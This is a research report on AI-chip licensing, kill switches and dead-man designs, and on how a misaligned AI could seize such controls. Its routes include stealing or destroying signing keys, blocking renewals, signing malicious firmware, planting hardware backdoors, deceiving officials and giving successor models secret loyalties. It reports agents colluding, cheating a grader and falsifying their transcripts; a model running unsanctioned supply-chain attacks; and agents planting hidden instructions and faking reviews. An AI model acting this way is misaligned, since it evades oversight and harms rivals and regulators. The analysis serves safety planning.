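
An attacker with physical access might try to disrupt a block's check with a laser or a sudden voltage change, but would have to succeed against thousands of separate circuits. Cutting and rewiring circuits with an ion beam is also difficult, because most common tools are too coarse for the features of an advanced chip.

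Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block so that a flaw in one algorithm would not unlock the chip. One kind uses no cryptography. The block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain the 50 that the block's nonce specifies. An eavesdropper who had seen about 100 licences might know half the secret bits and would on average have to guess 25 bits of the next licence. At one guess a second, trying every combination would take about a year.

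Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough. Smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to detect voltage attacks and to hide their secrets from someone measuring their power use. Petrie's estimate may leave too little room for that circuitry. The blocks also have no protective casing, so an attacker can work on each one directly.

### Rules that expire and fuses that blow

FlexHEG puts an AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor in one tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor can inspect all the data going in and out and can block the chip from operating.

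The guarantee processor's designers suggest that it might have to install a firmware update every three months and would block the chip if it missed one. This would keep security fixes and rules current. The interval is programmable, so whoever controls the updates could shorten it in an emergency. Whoever seized that control could block the chip by issuing an update that cut the interval to a few days and then issuing no more.

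The rules can also have an expiry date, after which the device either stops or allows only a baseline set of computations. FlexHEG could require an operating licence for all use of the chip, which would make the licence a general off-switch. It could also require one only for particular actions, such as very large training runs. In that case, whoever captured the licensing system could prevent rivals from training large new models but could not stop the models they were already running.

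Region locking would create another way to stop a chip, because the landmark's operator could shut the chip down by not answering its messages. The designers suggest letting chips rely on landmarks in several countries and making the messages anonymous, so the operator could not single out one chip. They concede that an operator might respond by ignoring all anonymous messages.

All these methods leave the chip intact, so valid permission could restart it, but the tamper response can be permanent. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the response erases the device's secrets, including the key the device uses to sign claims about itself. The designers could also have the response blow many microscopic fuses in the AI chip, so that the chip would never work again.

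An attacker who could trigger the fuses remotely could permanently disable the chips. The design therefore keeps the tamper detector and its response completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that no message can trigger the fuses. If engineers can achieve that separation, an AI with only network access could withhold permission but could not destroy the hardware without people or robots to reach the enclosures one at a time.

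Ansari thinks one enclosure would be easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but it would make the guarantee processor a single point of failure. Nobody has yet published how much passing all of a chip's data through a guard would slow the chip.

### How close these designs are to use

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, "requires R&D" or speculative. Embedded off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licensing are all rated "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Where earlier studies disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious rating.

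Remote disablement is rated separately as politically speculative, because many states would refuse to depend on a foreign authority's permission. Ansari is more optimistic about licences that build on the attestation hardware in today's chips, which could be feasible in the near term if they don't have to withstand a state with physical access to the chip. This is closer to Petrie's estimate that a firmware scheme could be ready within a year, although Petrie accepts that it would be open to physical attack.

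Much of the remaining research is about stopping owners from bypassing the licences on their chips. An AI trying to disable law-abiding rivals may not need licences that are so hard to bypass. A smuggler with a laboratory might defeat a firmware licence, but the same licence would still stop the chips of a company that had installed it as the law required, at least until the company's engineers found a way around it. An AI could therefore use licensing against its rivals before the technology was secure enough to satisfy a regulator.

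### Foster's proposal and Nvidia's objection

In May 2025, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* that Representative Bill Foster wanted to prevent chips from starting without the proper export licence. The Chip Security Act left this out. According to Infobae, Foster plans a bill for next year that would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting.

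In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Foster (2025) described how an expiring licence might stop a chip. The owner would renew each licence about every six months. At start-up, the chip would check the licence against a trusted timer, which Foster said Nvidia's GPU modules already contain, and would not start if the licence had expired. Because this check happens at start-up, a chip that stayed on might keep running after its licence expired unless the design included further checks.

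The scheme needs a secure start-up process that nobody can bypass, but Nvidia's public documents refer to a debug mode that appears to bypass it. Foster acknowledged that this problem was unresolved and said exported chips could not be allowed to have such a mode.

Foster wants licences partly to prevent smuggling and partly to enforce reporting. He expects governments to require reports on what developers do with large numbers of chips. He gave the example of Elon Musk deciding to stop reporting, which officials could raise when Musk's licence came up for renewal. If the bill follows that plan, leading American developers would depend on licences too, even though the Chip Security Act exempts their domestic chips.

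Supporters of licensing mostly present it as a tool for serious cases. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments and developers may choose licensing if AI development becomes risky enough to warrant it, or when they deal with less trusted parties. Petrie describes a case in which a leading developer discovers that a common training method produces power-seeking systems able to develop biological weapons. Regulators could stop the use of that method by withholding licence renewals, even on chips they could not find.

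Nvidia publicly rejects kill switches. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that the company has also firmly denied that its chips contain backdoors, or hidden means of access, after China's cybersecurity regulator questioned it about them. CAIS Action Fund, which supports location checks, quotes Nvidia's position that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." A monitoring program that customers choose to install can fit that principle, but a licence cannot, because it has to work against the wishes of whoever possesses the chip.

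In public debate, people often blur the difference between a kill command and a dead-man design. CAIS Action Fund describes a kill switch as something that would enable remote deactivation of GPUs. That definition also covers a compulsory licence, which can stop a chip without anyone sending an order.

Nvidia also disputes how much smuggling occurs. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, Transformer reported. The same article cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. By October 2026 the company was calling the diversion insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae. This weaker claim is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's decision the next month to make tracking compulsory for some foreign cloud providers.

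The new tracking rules still fall well short of a licence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who break them.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to resist going further, since foreign buyers may avoid a chip that another government can stop. But Petrie's firmware proposal suggests that manufacturers could also benefit. If licences reassured the US government, it might let them sell to customers whom export controls now exclude. American customers can already buy the chips, so they would take on the risk of a shutdown without gaining access.

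## Ways an AI could gain control of the switch

American developers could safely take on that risk only if nobody hostile could take over the licensing. A misaligned AI might try to do so in six ways. It could steal the signing keys, destroy them, block the service that delivers licences, get malicious firmware signed, plant a flaw in the chip's design, or gain influence over the licensing authority.

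Petrie lists versions of four of these among the attacks an off-switch must withstand: theft, destruction, blocking and a planted flaw. That analysis covers attacks by private groups and states. An AI could run hundreds of copies of itself at once, which few human groups could match, but it would need people or robots to get into a locked vault.

### Stealing the signing key

Petrie recommends keeping the signing keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without releasing the key. An intruder who controlled a computer connected to the module might get it to sign licences, but only until staff disconnected the computer, whereas a copy of the key would keep working anywhere.

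Under a dead-man design, a stolen key would let the AI license its own chips without limit, so regulators could no longer stop those chips by refusing to renew their licences. The AI's rivals would be unaffected, because the authority would still have the key and would keep licensing their chips. The AI also couldn't lock the authority out by changing the chips' keys, as in the smart-meter attack Anderson and Fuloria describe, because Petrie's main design fixes the public key in the circuits.

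If the chips instead obeyed a kill command, the stolen key would be enough to stop the rivals' chips.

| What the AI has captured | Chips that obey a kill command | Chips with a dead-man design |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the signing key | The AI can stop every chip its order reaches | The AI can license its own chips but cannot stop others |
| The power to keep the authority from signing or sending anything | The AI cannot stop any chip, but the authority cannot stop the AI's chips either | All chips stop when their licences run out, including the AI's |
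| Both | The AI can stop others, and the authority cannot stop the AI's chips | The AI can stop others and keep its own chips running |

A dead-man design therefore makes an AI's task harder, since it has to silence the authority as well as steal from it.

The theft of a key might leave few traces, though staff could find signs of a break-in, or an inspector could come across a chip running on a licence that the authority has no record of issuing. Even then, the authority could not retire the stolen key without also stopping its honest customers' chips, because chips built to Petrie's main design cannot switch to a new key. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft exposes only some of them.

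### How well AI systems break into networks

Governments have yet to set up an authority that licenses AI chips, so there are no known incidents involving one. Tests on other networks give some idea of how an AI might fare against such an authority.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called ranges, and measures how far AI models get in attacking them. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete, and AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts earlier in 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The network was small and undefended, and the models started with access to it.

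AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its defences include a dedicated computer for privileged administration, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection against malicious programs, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted route to the target. Each model started with a network connection but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems.

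Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so money would not be much of an obstacle to repeated attempts.

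The test was easier than an attack on a well-guarded authority would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human team was watching the network. AISI had also disabled a Windows feature that protects login credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

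OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can also find and combine flaws in hardened software. In one of the company's tests, the model built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In another, it combined several flaws in an operating system to get from an ordinary account to full control.

Together, these results make it plausible that an AI could gain administrator access at a licensing authority with ordinary defences. They are much weaker evidence that it could copy a key out of a hardware security module, or succeed while trained defenders were looking for it.

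### Destroying every copy of the key

Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the signing keys in several places, with physical barriers around each, because losing every copy would permanently disable the chips.

If an AI wiped only the authority's main computers, staff could restore the key from a backup. The AI would have to ruin all the backups too, and some might be on devices with no network connection. To reach those, it would need a human accomplice or would have to interfere with the backups when the authority made them. Encrypting the backups adds another weak point, because nobody can restore them if the decryption secret is lost.

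Destroying the keys would also stop the AI's own chips if they needed licences. The AI would gain far more by stealing a copy of the keys before destroying every other copy, because nobody else could then license a chip. Hardware security modules obstruct this plan by making the keys hard to copy.

Petrie's precautions against theft and destruction partly conflict. Each extra backup makes a key harder to destroy but gives a thief another copy to look for. Separate keys for each batch of chips limit the damage from a theft but would also let an attacker destroy the keys to its rivals' batches and spare its own.

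The authority could detect ruined backups by regularly restoring one and signing a trial licence with it. Without such tests, it might discover the damage only after it had lost the main copy.

### Blocking the licence service

An AI could prevent the licences from arriving without tampering with the keys. Disabling the authority's servers would affect every customer, but cutting the connection to one rival's data centre would spare the AI's own supply of licences.

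Owners would notice the blockage almost immediately because their renewals would fail. They might take longer to learn the cause, since an attack can look like an ordinary outage at first.

If licences last for days, as Petrie proposes, the authority would have time to deliver new ones by hand. In Petrie's example, each chip has 1,000 security blocks that each produce a 128-bit nonce, which comes to 16 kilobytes per chip. A cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about 1.6 gigabytes, which a courier could carry on a memory stick. The signed licences would take up a few times more space.

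Emergency deliveries work only if the authority can still sign. To turn a short outage into a long one, an AI would have to obstruct the signing computers or the emergency deliveries as well as the network. It would have to keep several operations going at once while people tried to undo them.

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents showed they could organise something of this kind. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the AI evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging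 Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The agents divided up the work. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of their assignments. Some risked their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group. Less than three days after the first message on the board, most of the agents using it were taking part in the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure.

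METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated program would score their tasks. They were trying to cheat on a test, which doesn't suggest a plan to disable other AI systems. The incident is therefore better evidence of what many agents can do together than of how they would act against a rival.

It also showed that an investigator cannot always trust an agent's records. The agents researched ways to falsify the transcripts of their own work, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A licensing authority could have the same trouble establishing what happened if an intruder had been able to edit its logs. Earlier detection may be possible, since OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

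### Malicious firmware with a valid signature

Chips accept any firmware with a valid signature from the manufacturer. An AI could steal the key the manufacturer uses to sign firmware, or it could get its own code into an update before the manufacturer signs it.

A malicious firmware update could make a dead-man design work almost like a kill command. In Petrie's firmware scheme, the update could replace the regulator's public key so that the chip rejected genuine licences. In the embedded design, firmware cannot change the keys, but it manages the rest of the chip, so a malicious version could leave the chip idle even if its owner had valid licences.

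The update would still have to reach the chips, so owners who wait before installing new firmware would have some protection. A compulsory deadline, like the three-month one suggested for FlexHEG, would limit how long they could wait. The AI could spare its own chips by not installing the update on them, or by having the firmware act only on chips with certain identity numbers.

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it in a related situation, a simulated security exercise, and recorded whether it attacked software outside the scope of the exercise. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder alters software that the victim later installs from a trusted source. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra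 still did so occasionally when AISI's new instructions limited the exercise to the listed local systems.

Before attacking, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI looked more closely at the ten scenarios in which the model had misbehaved most in early testing. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that in these scenarios, the model frequently reasoned about the scope of the exercise and often attacked anyway. Many runs ended early because it could not solve a simulated CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps out automated users, or could not obtain a disposable email address.

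AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and it warned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. The model's targets were open-source projects, which commonly accept code from strangers, whereas a chip manufacturer can restrict who changes its firmware. But that restriction would not keep out an AI that the manufacturer used to write or review the code.

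Engineers might catch the malicious code in review, or see the first few machines fail if the manufacturer released the update gradually. A gradual release would not expose code that stayed inactive until a later date. Attestation could show which chips had installed the update, but would report them as healthy if the manufacturer had approved that version.

### A flaw planted in the chip's design

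Petrie's list of hardware attacks includes a backdoor added during design or manufacture to bypass or misuse the security blocks. To add one, an AI would have to alter the design files, or the software that engineers use to produce them, in a way that passed the engineers' checks. Modern chips contain many ready-made blocks from outside suppliers, so the change could also enter through a supplier.

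A backdoor that stopped the chip on a secret signal would give the AI a kill command that needs no signing key. Software updates might be unable to remove the backdoor, because it would be in the circuits. Petrie warns that accidental flaws in the security blocks could also stop legitimate work, so engineers might mistake a deliberate flaw for an ordinary fault.

The main obstacle to planting a hardware backdoor is time. Hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and new AI chips take even longer to replace old ones. An AI would have to plant the backdoor long before it knew which rivals it would face or which chips it would use itself. Its developer might also have replaced the AI by the time the chips were in use. A later system could exploit the backdoor only if it knew about it and shared the earlier system's goal.

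Design audits and physical inspection of sample chips could reveal the change. Zero Energy and the supply-chain test measured attacks on networks and software, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could hide a flaw from the specialists who check a chip.

### Deceiving the officials

Petrie leaves open how the authority would decide whom to license. Even perfectly protected keys would not help if someone misled officials into making the wrong decision.

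An AI could supply false evidence that a rival had broken the rules. For example, it could make an honest company's chips look smuggled by delaying their replies to a location check. If officials then declined to renew the company's licences, its chips would stop working even though nobody had stolen a key or broken into the licence service.

The AI would probably have to do this to one company at a time. The targeted company would know immediately that it had lost its licences and could demand an inspection. The company's best protection would be a rule that let its chips keep running while officials heard its appeal, but officials who believed they were dealing with a dangerous AI project might well refuse to wait.

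Models have already tried to deceive people who review software. In the simulated supply-chain test, GPT-6 Astra invented identities to mislead developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate case in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test. OpenAI says that two of the 19 events AISI identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol and that the rest involved another laboratory's models. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison describes one event in which an agent submitted a code change containing hidden instructions for AI systems to a project, and a second agent pretended to have reviewed the code. Willison was not surprised by the attacks, because AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled their filters.

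The agents in that test had instructions to break into three simulated networks, and AISI had not authorised them to attack anything else. It is hard to know how such agents understood the boundary between simulated and real. Anthropic says that in four other incidents, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Misleading someone about a code change is also much easier than persuading a government to shut down a leading AI company.

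### Running the authority's work

Officials might also give the authority's work to an AI. Software would have to sign the licences anyway, because there would be too many for people to review. The authority might then use an AI to decide which customers qualify, look for signs of smuggling and answer complaints.

O'Gara and colleagues mention this kind of voluntary delegation as one way people could lose control of AI, because companies and states may hand over decisions to stay competitive. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how small groups could use AI to seize power, the research organisation Forethought expects that governments may automate significant functions to improve services and efficiency, or to replace employees with more loyal AI systems. It adds that leaders may deploy AI with less scrutiny during a war or other emergency.

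An AI with this job could approve its own chips and hold up its rivals' renewals without a copy of the signing key. That would give it the equivalent of both captures in the dead-man column of the table. It could also do this gradually, by asking a rival for more paperwork or putting the rival's requests at the back of the queue.

How precisely the AI could choose its targets would depend on the design. In Petrie's firmware scheme, each licence names one chip, so the AI could refuse licences for specific chips. In the main embedded design, each chip produces a nonce, a random number that does not reveal which chip it came from, so the AI would have to refuse requests by customer. The customer might get around this by having another company submit its nonces.

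Customers who lost their licences would complain. Officials could dismiss a single refusal as an error, but repeated refusals of the AI's competitors would be harder to explain. Officials would be much slower to notice this pattern if the same AI also answered the complaints and wrote the reports they relied on. If they did become suspicious, they could take the work back, as long as people still had access to the keys and knew how to run the service.

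### Loyalties hidden in the authority's AI

An authority would presumably test an AI before giving it such work, but a hidden loyalty could survive those tests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The actor, whom the paper calls the principal, might be a foreign state or an executive at an AI company.

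Forethought considers company executives the most likely source of secret loyalties. In its scenario, an executive has AI systems train the next model and instructs them to make it secretly loyal to the executive. Each model then does the same to its successor, until a government or an army deploys one. If AI systems had already replaced most of the human developers, few people would be in a position to notice.

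A misaligned AI could use the same method to serve its own goal. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* includes a misaligned AI among the attackers who might corrupt a model's training data to give the model a secret loyalty. *AI Integrity* (2026) also lists a misaligned AI as a threat, and says it has direct internal access to the systems and data used in training. An outside hacker would have to break in to get that access.

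A misaligned AI working inside a developer could gain control of chip licensing by influencing the training of a later model, which the licensing authority would then buy and put in charge of renewals. The later model would behave well until the moment came to favour one side. Each step is possible in principle, but the AI would have to avoid detection at both the developer and the authority, and it could not be sure that the authority would choose that model.

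Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that secret loyalties vary in how wide a range of circumstances activates them and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. A licensing model with a narrow loyalty might withhold one company's licences when it receives a particular signal. Testers could easily miss this, because they would have to find the signal to trigger the behaviour. A model that constantly looked for chances to help its principal would be more flexible, but testers would have more opportunities to catch it.

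In April 2025, Forethought expected that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. Developers could already train models to deceive users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. The 2026 position paper, however, reports that researchers can already train openly available models to have secret loyalties that black-box audits miss. In these audits, the auditor can question a model but not examine its inner workings. The paper also mentions a leading model in public use that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Neither finding shows that an AI has passed a loyalty of its own to a successor.

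An authority could demand access to a model's internal workings and training data, which would help its auditors. Forethought warns that auditors may not get enough access, and that their AI tools may be weaker than the leading developer's. If one company were far ahead, the authority might have to rely on that company to check its own model.

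## Which chips would stop, which would keep running, and for how long

Taking control of chip licensing would help an AI only if some of its own hardware was exempt. Otherwise, cutting off every licence would stop the AI along with its rivals, and the people who restarted the chips would decide what ran on them.

The AI's chips might be exempt because it holds a stolen signing key and can license them itself, because it has broken their locks, or because they never had a lock. The exempt share could be small. If all other chips stopped, an AI with 5% of the world's AI computing power would control all that still worked. But exempt chips would be conspicuous after a general shutdown, because investigators would look for data centres still drawing full power.

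An attacker who wanted all AI to stop would not need to exempt any chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mentions an earlier proposal that someone use advanced AI to do something like "melting all GPUs" to prevent a loss of control over superintelligence. A misaligned AI might also accept a temporary shutdown of all AI chips, since its files would survive on disk, but only if it were confident that somebody would restart it before its rivals.

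### A signatory that refuses to sign

Aarne and Petrie describe an attack by a state that has exempted its own chips. In the international agreement they propose, FlexHEG devices enforce common rules on AI development. A few major states or blocs, called approvers, each hold a signing key. A device accepts new firmware, which contains the current rules, only if every approver has signed it. Each firmware version expires, the earliest perhaps after a month, and a device locks down if it has no newer version.

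Aarne and Petrie chose unanimity so that no group could impose rules on the rest. But unanimity also lets any approver stop everyone's chips by not signing updates. That threat is normally weak, because the approver's own chips would lock too. It becomes serious if the approver has secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips. The approver could then refuse to sign and wait for the others' chips to lock, while its own kept running past the deadline without following the rules.

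The approver would probably need a software flaw. Opening enclosures and altering chips by hand would take a lot of labour, whereas one firmware flaw might free many devices very quickly. The refusal would also keep the flaw from being fixed, since any firmware fix would need the attacker's signature.

Aarne and Petrie's attacker is a state, but the argument also applies to a misaligned AI that acts through one approver. The AI would have to free the chips it uses and keep that approver from signing, but it would not have to forge anything or break into the other approvers' systems. It might persuade officials that the proposed rules were unfair or that another bloc was cheating, and the result would look to outsiders like a stalled negotiation.

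An AI would face one difficulty that a state would not. Unless it had also freed the chips of companies in the approver's own country, those chips would lock down with everyone else's, giving the officials a strong reason to sign. The AI could make signing impossible by destroying every copy of the approver's signing key. The manufacturer loads the approvers' public keys into each device during assembly, and an update is valid only with all the signatures, so losing one approver's key would block every future update. Aarne and Petrie propose letting some of the approvers extend an expiring version, which could keep the chips running whether an approver withheld its signature or lost its key.

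### When each bloc can stop the other

Aarne and Petrie also consider giving states this power deliberately. In their simplest version of a mutual veto, each bloc could disable much of the other blocs' AI hardware by withholding operating licences. A narrower veto would cover only new kinds of training run or large expansions in the use of existing models, but it would be harder to build.

Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use the veto regularly. A country that was falling behind could threaten a veto to make the leader slow down or share its technology. They compare this to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, *Superintelligence Strategy*'s name for a situation in which states deter one another from destabilising AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, for example with cyberattacks. Withholding a licence would do less damage than most sabotage, because it would leave the data centre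 intact.

The mutual veto deters states because each bloc needs the other's permission to run its chips. If one cut off the other's licences, the other would retaliate, and both would soon be without working chips. Retaliation would do much less harm to an AI running on exempt hardware. If that AI captured one bloc's veto, it could use it to provoke the other bloc into retaliating. It might even benefit, because the retaliation would stop the chips of people in its own bloc who could oppose it.

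The victim could avoid this by working out that an AI was responsible and continuing to license the first bloc's chips. That would be a hard decision for a government whose data centres were shutting down, especially if the blocs had set up the veto because they distrusted each other.

### What would deter an attacker

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when two states would keep an agreement. They set the value of keeping it at 1, and the value of losing an AI race at 0. A catastrophe is also worth 0. The model then needs three numbers:

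- U(W) is the value of winning the race, compared with keeping the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe, such as a major war or a loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the side that breaks the agreement first, or defects, would win the race if no catastrophe occurred.

The expected value of defecting first is these three combined: the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the chance of winning. Neither side gains by defecting as long as

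U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Multiplying 1.5 by the 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 1.35, and 1 divided by 1.35 is 0.74. A state would therefore defect only if it thought defecting gave it more than a 74% chance of winning, or roughly three-to-one odds.

The 10% is based partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The value of winning is more of a guess, and raising it from 1.5 to 2 lowers the threshold from 74% to 56%.

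At a high enough risk of catastrophe, even certain victory would not justify defecting. Setting P(W|D) to 1 in the inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W), or one in three when winning is worth 1.5. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/U(W), which would be two in three, but that does not follow from their formula.

The refusal to sign would make defection more attractive. If an agreement relies only on verification, the betrayed side can leave as soon as it detects the cheating, so the first defector's chance of winning may stay close to 50%. Aarne and Petrie expect the defector to have a larger advantage when chips enforce the rules, because the betrayed side remains bound by them. If the betrayed side's chips also locked down, the defector's chance might rise to, say, 95%. With the same values for winning and catastrophe, the expected value of defecting would be 1.28, and the agreement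 would no longer be stable.

A misaligned AI would put different numbers into the formula. A state fears a race partly because people might lose control of AI, but a misaligned AI would count that loss as a win if it were the AI that escaped. It might also place little value on keeping the agreement, since people would go on supervising it. Suppose it values winning ten times as much as continuing under supervision and sees the same 10% risk of catastrophe. It would then defect if its chance of success were above 11%.

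Some dangers would still deter a misaligned AI. A nuclear war could destroy its data centres, a failed attempt would expose it, and an AI with different goals might win instead. An AI that expected people to trust it more each year would also have a reason to wait.

Fear does not reliably restrain states either. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that states under competitive pressure may accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model treats defeat by a rival state as no better than destruction by an AI. Most governments would probably prefer defeat, which makes racing somewhat more tempting than the model suggests.

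### How quickly the licences would run out

Suppose every licence in a fleet of chips lasts T days and the expiry dates are evenly spread. If renewals stop, a fraction t/T of the chips will have stopped after t days, and all of them by day T. The table compares licences of three lengths.

| Time since renewals stopped | 1-day licences | 7-day licences | 90-day licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 50% stopped | 7% stopped | 0.6% stopped |
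| 1 day | 100% | 14% | 1% |
| 3 days | 100% | 43% | 3% |
| 7 days | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| 90 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These lengths are close to published proposals, from Petrie's daily licences to FlexHEG's three-month firmware updates.

The damage from an interruption depends on how long the repair takes relative to the length of the licences. If the authority recovered after three days, owners with 90-day licences would hardly notice, while those with one-day licences would have all their chips down for two days. If the repair took 30 days, a fleet on seven-day licences would lose 88% of its computing time over that period, which is little better than the 98% lost with one-day licences. A fleet on 90-day licences would lose 17%.

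Long licences therefore protect honest owners against a captured authority, though they also give smugglers more time.

The same arithmetic limits what a state could gain by using a mutual veto first. If licences last seven days and the victim retaliates after one day, the attacker is never ahead by more than one-seventh of its fleet, and all the chips on both sides have stopped by the eighth day.

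Real fleets could stop sooner than the table suggests. A large training run links thousands of chips, so when the first few stop, the whole run may stall until engineers rearrange the work. If all the chips run firmware that expires on the same date, they will all stop together on that date. Because Petrie's security blocks lose their allowance in a power cut, an AI that could both block the licences and interrupt the electricity at a rival's data centre could stop the chips there without waiting for anything to expire.

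How much an AI could do in a week depends on how fast it works. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, describes a system that speeds up AI research 200-fold. Seven days at that rate would equal almost four years of research at the ordinary pace, compared with two weeks if the system only doubled the pace. But the fictional system belongs to a developer with half the world's AI computing power, and an AI confined to a small number of exempt chips would probably work much more slowly.

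### Chips that carry no control

So far, the calculation has assumed that all the rivals' chips need licences. In practice, some would be too old to have the control or would come from manufacturers that do not install it.

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power. A misaligned AI has 5, all exempt, and everyone else has 95. The next table shows the position after every licence has run out.

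| Share of everyone else's computing power with no control | Units everyone else still has | The AI's share of what is running |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 4.75 | 51% |
| 20% | 19 | 21% |
| 50% | 47.5 | 10% |
| 80% | 76 | 6% |

The AI had 5% of the computing power before the attack. If half of everyone else's computing power lacked the control, a completely successful attack would only roughly double the AI's share, and it would reveal that something was badly wrong. To dominate, the AI would need nearly all its rivals' chips to carry the control, or a lot of exempt hardware of its own.

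Long licences would reduce the effect further. A week into the attack, a fleet with half its chips uncontrolled would still have 50% of all its chips running if the controlled chips had one-day or seven-day licences, and 96% if they had 90-day licences. If only a fifth were uncontrolled, the figures would be 20% and 94%.

Most chips would probably be outside the controls for some years after they were introduced. Ansari cites an estimate that deployment would take four years. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary on a proposed AI treaty, suggests that adding secure monitoring to existing chips could take only one to two years if authorities were already tracking them. Petrie's firmware licence might reach existing chips even sooner.

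Aarne and Petrie would have governments count the remaining chips, inspect them and retrofit some. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards. Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker than its data-centre chips for AI work, but they are scattered among many owners. The uncontrolled share would therefore shrink but not disappear. Authorities would also try to stop anyone from gathering uncontrolled chips into large clusters, so the chips left might be able to run existing models but not train a leading one.

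To a regulator, these chips are a loophole, but they would also be a safeguard if a misaligned AI captured the controls. Who has them matters as much as how many there are. If most belonged to gamers and universities, the teams trying to stop the AI might have few. The AI could also be using some of them.

### Slowed, locked or lost for good

In the example of 100 units, slowing everyone else's 95 units to 1% of their normal speed would leave them with the equivalent of 0.95 units. The AI's 5 units would then make up 84% of the computing power in use.

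A locked chip is undamaged, so the loss normally lasts only as long as the interruption. Destroying the signing keys could make the loss permanent. Petrie's main design fixes the public key in the chip's circuits, so nobody can switch a finished chip to a new signing key. Once every copy of the original signing key is destroyed, the chip uses up its remaining allowance and then stops for good.

Petrie prefers fixing the public key in the circuit to writing it into one-time programmable memory after manufacture, because somebody might write the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. However, a key fixed in the circuit cannot be corrected later.

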